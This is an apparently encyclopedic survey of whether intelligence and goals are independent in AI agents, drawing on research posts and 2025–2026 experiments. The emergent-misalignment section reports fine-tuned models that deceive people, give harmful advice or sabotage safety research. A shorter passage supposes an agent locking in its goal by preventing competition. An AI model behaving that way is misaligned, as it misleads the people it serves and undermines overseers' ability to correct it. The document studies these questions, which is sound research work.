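Taylor also uses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Some statements can never be proved or refuted, and logic does not force the algorithm toward one probability for these. But the algorithm revises its estimates as it reasons further and makes them more consistent. These estimates behave neither like ordinary beliefs nor like fixed values. A commenter replied that if such a statement matters to a goal, the difficulty comes from the goal itself, which the strong thesis already allows for.

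The argument with the clearest consequences for efficiency is about concepts. An agent has to express its goal in terms of what it thinks exists, and a more intelligent agent may come to think that different things exist. Taylor suggests that paperclips are a natural category for a mind of about human intelligence but less natural for one that understands physics much more deeply. The agent would then have to translate its old goal into new terms, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for this. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post that builds on Taylor's, calls this translation a tax. It accepts that paperclip maximizers are possible but expects them to lose to agents that value intelligence and power directly.

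Neither post estimates how large the tax would be. An agent that values intelligence also has to decide what counts as intelligence when its concepts change. The paid agent would have much the same problem, since it has to know what a paperclip is to collect its money. Taylor largely accepts the thought experiment about payment but points out that a smarter agent would also revise its beliefs about what the aliens will reward. Unlike an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake, though, the paid agent can ask the aliens what they would accept.

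In reply to Taylor, one commenter argued that the weak thesis still holds despite these objections, and that designers could protect an agent against rogue internal processes with something like an immune system. Taylor guessed that intelligence and values are only about 3 degrees apart, on a scale where 0 is complete convergence and 90 is full independence, while the commenter guessed 60. Taylor admitted that it was unclear what the 3-degree figure measured.

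Taylor later gave a more concrete example in a comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*. A learning system rewarded only for beating Minecraft fails in practice, but one rewarded for exploring and collecting resources is much more likely to win. With that kind of learning, some goals produce more capable agents than others. Taylor concluded that "orthogonality holds for almost no architectures", though there may be one for which it does. One such architecture is enough for the weak thesis, but the efficient version also requires it to be about as good as the best architecture. The bias of a particular learning method therefore matters if no unbiased method can match it.

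### What would refute the efficient version

Arbital counts only the problem of finding actions that produce paperclips as the difficulty of a paperclip maximizer's goal, so any special trouble in keeping the goal or passing it on to successors counts against the thesis. Without this rule, a defender could make this version of the thesis true by definition by treating every difficulty the maximizer has as part of the difficulty of its goal.

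Suppose that an agent paid to achieve either of two goals would find them equally easy. The best agent that has the first goal as its own uses 1% of its resources to keep that goal stable, and the best agent that has the second uses 30%. If this reduces their capability by the same percentages, the second goal refutes the thesis at Yudkowsky's standard of 95% efficiency, but not at 50%. If the second goal were to make paperclips and the agent used the 30% to count them instead, the thesis would be unaffected, because a paid agent would have to count them too.

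By this rule, Christiano's rogue internal processes would be evidence against the thesis if suppressing them took more resources for some goals than for others. The resources needed to translate "paperclip" into new concepts would count only insofar as they exceeded what a paid agent would use on the same problem.

It would be hard to make such evidence conclusive. The thesis is still an existence claim, so a critic has to show that no design avoids the loss of efficiency, and Aaronson's essay explains why such proofs are so difficult. Researchers could at least find a pattern if every efficient design they tried drifted away from some easily achievable goals but not others. Evidence for the thesis would be easier to recognize. A paperclip maximizer that matched the best other agents on the same hardware would confirm the thesis for paperclips, but not for human values, the goal Christiano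 thought more likely to fail.

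## Restricting the thesis to agents produced by training

Developers of current AI systems train a neural network rather than writing a planner and giving it a utility function. The network contains a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights, and an algorithm changes them little by little so that the network's outputs score better on some measure. In the first stage of training a language model, called pretraining, the measure is how well the network predicts the next word in a huge body of text. In later stages, called post-training, it is usually how well people or other programs rate the model's answers. The same updates can both make the model more knowledgeable and change which outcomes it favors.

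Trained agents are the hardest case for a proof based on tables or searches, because a trained network may have no separate utility function to replace. According to *Orthogonality is expensive*, humans and powerful deep learning systems are modular to different degrees, and neither is fully orthogonal.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. Training selects answers that satisfy users, and these usually have to be both factually correct and morally acceptable, so a model acquires knowledge and values together. The article puts the probability that a language model would propose turning the world into paperclips at zero. This doesn't follow from the fact that knowledge and values are learned together. Children learn words and table manners at the same dinners, but a child in a ruder family would learn much the same words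 and different manners. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models can also learn the same knowledge with different values.

### Attainability and likelihood

The thesis about trained agents combines two claims that need different evidence. The first, attainability, is that for many goals, some training run produces a capable agent with that goal. The second, likelihood, is about which goals ordinary training produces.

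Let $t$ range over the training runs that people could carry out, and let $A(t)$ be the agent that results. As before, $H(x,g)$ means that $x$ has the final goal $g$, and $C(x)$ is its capability. Attainability for a goal $g$ is then

$$\exists t\,\bigl(H(A(t),g) \wedge C(A(t)) \ge c\bigr),$$

while likelihood is the probability

$$P\bigl(H(A(t),g) \mid C(A(t)) \ge c\bigr)$$

when $t$ is one of the runs that developers actually choose. If a developer deliberately trained a capable paperclip maximizer, this would prove attainability for paperclips. The likelihood could still be close to zero if nobody ever did it by accident.

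A lookup table and the argument behind it are not evidence for either claim. A network with a million 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. Because this number is finite, for every goal some setting is at least as good as all the others. But a training run with a million updates visits only about a million settings, and which ones depends on the data, the measure and the starting point. The best setting for making paperclips exists whether or not any feasible run ends near it.

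A defender of the thesis could propose training a network to imitate a paperclip maximizer. This might work with enough examples, but someone would first need a capable paperclip maximizer to produce them. To avoid this circularity, the definition of attainability has to exclude training on data from the kind of agent whose attainability is in question.

The post *The orthogonality question is an engineering question* asks whether people can realistically create a general intelligence with a given goal. It answers that the evidence so far points toward "no", because systems with narrow training goals have remained narrow. Protein-folding models only fold proteins, and chess engines only play chess. The post acknowledges that each such failure is usually weak evidence. The evidence is even weaker because these systems had narrow experience as well as narrow goals. A chess engine has only encountered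 chess, whereas a person who cares only about chess may still have learned physics at school. A fairer test would train a system on a wide range of tasks and reward it in all of them for the same narrow result.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This is much easier to establish than the claim that many goals are attainable, since one capable trained system without concern for human welfare would be enough. But the example has to be a trained system, because someone who believes that training always produces such concern can still accept that a paperclip-maximizing lookup table is possible.

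### The 2026 dispute over selection pressure

On April 30, 2026, LessWrong user lumpenspace published *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. The post accepts "logical orthogonality", the mere possibility of a brilliant paperclip maximizer, but rejects "empirical orthogonality", the view that arbitrary and stupid goals are still a plausible outcome after realistic training, self-modification and competition.

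The post's own claim concerns agents that arise, persist, improve themselves and compete in rich environments. Among these, Lumpenspace expects an advantage for agents whose goals involve gaining intelligence, keeping options open and understanding more of the world. Lumpenspace offers humans as weak evidence, since evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley and they went on to map the cosmic microwave background. Lumpenspace infers that goals become more general as intelligence increases, and does not expect the result to be kind to humans.

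The post also lists findings that would count against it. One would be that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets even when their concepts change radically. Another would be that, in complex environments, agents with rigid, narrow targets routinely beat agents that optimize for intelligence.

Lumpenspace considers lock-in the strongest objection. An agent with a stupid goal might need to win only once, if it could then prevent all further competition. Lumpenspace replies that keeping such a position would require great intelligence. That is probably true, but the agent could value intelligence purely as a means of staying in control. A commenter on the post doubted that competition favors intelligence at all, because ants are very successful and huge numbers of simple, quickly copied agents might outcompete very smart ones. Someone else objected that an AI could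 notice that its goal was an accident of training and keep it anyway, since people know that evolution shaped their values and still care about them.

All of this concerns likelihood, and one commenter replied that it contradicts neither the weak nor the strong thesis. The commenter read both as claims about someone building a mind from scratch with a deep understanding of intelligence, rather than about minds that people grow or find by searching through programs. They thought it obviously false that every goal is equally likely to emerge from competition, and were not sure whether the strong thesis was true. Arbital's wording supports the commenter's reading, since it denies extra difficulty only "in the existence of an intelligent agent that pursues a goal".

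For trained systems, a defender who gives this reply concedes most of the charge of triviality. The critics concluded that the table proof gives no information about systems that become competent in a particular way, such as by learning, and the reply implies the same about the thesis itself. Even a complete proof of the strong thesis would leave open which goals training can produce, and today's leading AI systems are all trained. The defender can still warn people not to rely on intelligence alone to produce good goals, but needs separate evidence to claim that training could produce a capable agent with bad goals, and further evidence to claim that it probably will.

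The reply also creates a problem for lumpenspace. If the strong thesis is only about design from scratch, an argument about selection does not refute it, despite the post's title.

### What a general agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves that agents able to achieve many different goals must have learned a model of their world. The theorem also applies to trained agents. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the rules never change. Goals are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or choices among such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

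Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The theorem says that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle 51 subgoals in sequence and 0.03 if it can handle 501.

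The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes opens a door. The agent commits in advance either to the door's opening more than 30 times in 100 presses or to its opening 30 times or fewer, and succeeds if it is right. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely, which indicates whether the probability of a press opening the door is above or below about 30%. Repeating the choice with other numbers narrows the estimate. A second theorem shows that agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action need no such model.

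Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to less general agents.

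These results give attainability some indirect support. A model of the world is useful for almost any goal, so a trained agent that can follow many different instructions already has much of the knowledge that a paperclip maximizer would need. But the agents in the theorem receive each goal from outside. The theorem has no bearing on likelihood, and it doesn't show that training could turn one of those goals into the agent's own final goal, or that the agent would remain as capable afterward. Because it also covers giant lookup tables, it shows that the information is present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses a model to plan.

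### Narrow training with broad effects

Other researchers change the dispositions of models that are already capable. Fine-tuning is additional training of an existing model, usually on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that it can have surprisingly broad effects. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes this and related work showing that models that learn one narrow kind of misbehavior, such as writing insecure code, can begin to give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

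The size of the effect varies widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models, one each for medicine, finance and sports, on 168 prompts unrelated to their training, with eight answers per prompt. The medicine and sports models each gave misaligned answers 27% of the time, and the finance model did so 35% of the time. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and its severity increased with model size (a correlation of 0.67). The models usually mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided most of the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance.

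These findings are mainly about likelihood, since they show which dispositions appear when nobody trains for them directly. The model's earlier training matters too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how it would behave afterward.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is not very likely to generalize its goals wildly. Emergent misalignment is a problem for this view, because the affected models had also learned from vast amounts of text. But their misbehavior, such as giving bad advice and deceiving people, is common among humans. One explanation that Jagadeesh and colleagues discuss is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, and narrow training on misbehavior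 selects a harmful one. If so, ordinary training might often produce bad goals, but rarely ones as alien as making paperclips.

For attainability, it matters most whether the misaligned models are as capable as before. If they are, nearly the same training can produce a capable model with either good or bad dispositions. If they have mostly become confused, the experiments provide little evidence about whether competence and bad goals can go together. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that the usual tests can mistake a loss of capability for misalignment. They built a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misbehavior separately, compares the results with those of harmless control prompts, and tracks capability, coherence and refusals. Across eight models and 13 training datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment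 could misbehave in very different ways.

Measuring the loss is difficult when the training rewards bad answers. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, and its score on a medical benchmark fell by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score on a set of general alignment questions fell more, by 0.46. The medical score could have fallen because the model lost medical knowledge or merely because it stopped using it. Testing the model on subjects not covered by the training would help distinguish these explanations.

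### Preferences that grow more alike

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that preferences varied less among larger language models than among smaller ones, whereas one might expect equal variation if capability and values were unrelated among trained models. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices.

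More capable models had more coherent preferences. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences among three outcomes a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. More capable models also had preferences more similar to one another's. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers pretrain their models on overlapping text.

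*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this with 20 models from ten providers, but made the models carry out the tasks they chose. Coherence again increased with capability. The models largely agreed about which types of questions they preferred to answer, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. They agreed less about which sectors of the economy they preferred to work in, where most correlations were between 0.5 and 0.6 and a few were around zero.

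Surprisingly, almost every model preferred questions whose best answers resemble what models write when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues argue that post-training rewards do not easily explain this preference, so we shouldn't assume that a model's preferences simply copy what its developers rewarded.

The evidence that models have stable values is mixed. Wang and colleagues report that Yamin and colleagues (2026) found only moderate coherence in models' choices. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries changes with the deployment context, and questions whether a single set of utilities can describe a model.

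Even if the correlation between capability and values is real, it does not refute the weak thesis. All 23 models could have exactly the same preferences, and a model with different training could still have others. The weak thesis doesn't predict the correlation either, because the thesis would be equally true if the preferences of large models were scattered at random.

The correlation is evidence about likelihood, but only for models with similar training. It fits Goertzel's interdependency thesis, but it doesn't show that intelligence causes the shared values. More training on the same internet text could make models both more capable and more alike in their values. To separate the effect of intelligence from that of the training data, researchers have to train equally capable models on different data.

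### Similar models with different training

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this on a modest scale in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four language models with 6.9 billion weights each, varying only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from web text with most discussions of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then answered thousands of questions about what an AI assistant should do, choosing between an aligned and a misaligned option. The synthetic documents had described situations similar to those in some of the questions.

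| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding the documents about well-behaved AI reduced average performance on seven capability tests by at most four percentage points. The four models then went through the same post-training. When the instructions also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained with these documents still chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary text.

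This is good evidence that text about AI affects which dispositions a model acquires, which bears on likelihood. It also gives attainability limited support, because changing about 1% of the text changed the model's choices a lot and its capability only a little. But random answers to a choice between two options would be misaligned half the time, so a rate of 51% doesn't show a consistent preference for misaligned actions, though it could be an average of firm preferences in both directions. The experiment produced one model with a clear tendency toward good behavior and none with an equally clear tendency toward bad behavior. The bad documents had no lasting harmful effect, since after post-training the model trained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text.

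Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar comparison with reinforcement learning. They gave two models the same amount of training, but for one they replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. This model did better than the other on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and beneficial behavior.

As a control, a third model trained on the same additional conversations, but with rewards for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. The conversations alone therefore do not explain the change in behavior.

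The beneficial model showed no loss of capability. Its score rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on graduate-level science questions and from 23.4% to 30.5% on software engineering tasks. It also improved on competition mathematics, from 66.2% to 71.0%, though that difference could be due to chance. The main drawback was that it refused slightly more requests in everyday conversations, 2.7% instead of 1.5%.

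Of these experiments, this one tests attainability most directly, because developers changed what they rewarded and then measured capability. But it shows only that a capable model can become better behaved. Someone who thinks that good values and intelligence support each other would have predicted the same result. The higher scores don't establish that view, because the two models in the capability comparison differed in both their data and their rewards, and the additional conversations may have been useful practice in themselves. To support orthogonality, developers would have to train a third model just as thoroughly toward a bad or pointless goal and find that it did equally well.

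### What an adequate test would hold fixed

A test of the restricted thesis would train copies of the same pretrained network on the same tasks, with the same amount of computing, and vary only the reward. In a simulated company, for example, one copy might be rewarded for the well-being of customers, another for the number of paperclips in the warehouse, and a third for the number of blue envelopes. The goals would have to be about equally easy to achieve and measure. Otherwise, differences in their difficulty could be mistaken for effects on intelligence.

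A model whose only goal is to get paperclips might do badly on a biology exam because its score doesn't affect how many it gets. Researchers would have to tie every model's score on the capability tests to its goal, for instance by awarding paperclips or envelopes according to the score.

Detecting small differences would require large samples. If two models each answer about half of 1,000 questions correctly, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points from chance alone. A sample of that size is barely enough to detect a five-point handicap, and detecting a one-point handicap with the same confidence would take about 25,000 questions. Training results also vary by chance, so each goal would need several training runs.

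Even equal scores would not be enough if the models had acquired only dispositions, not final goals. A model could learn to choose the option with more paperclips whenever someone offers it a choice, yet never plan to get more. Researchers already disagree about how this distinction applies to existing models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged "in a meaningful sense", partly because the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose one thing over another.

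*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives a reason for the more cautious usage. In seven models, a fitted utility function predicted 94% of held-out choices. But the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior, with preferences failing to work as incentives. A person who says they would love to visit Japan but makes no effort to win a free trip there may have a preference without a goal.

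A good test would therefore also give each model a long project in unfamiliar surroundings, block its usual methods, and see whether it finds another way to the same result. If the paperclip model did this as well as the others, that would prove attainability for paperclips at that level of capability. The full claim requires similar results for many goals. None of the experiments above trained a model toward a goal as arbitrary as paperclips, so they did not test attainability for goals of that kind.
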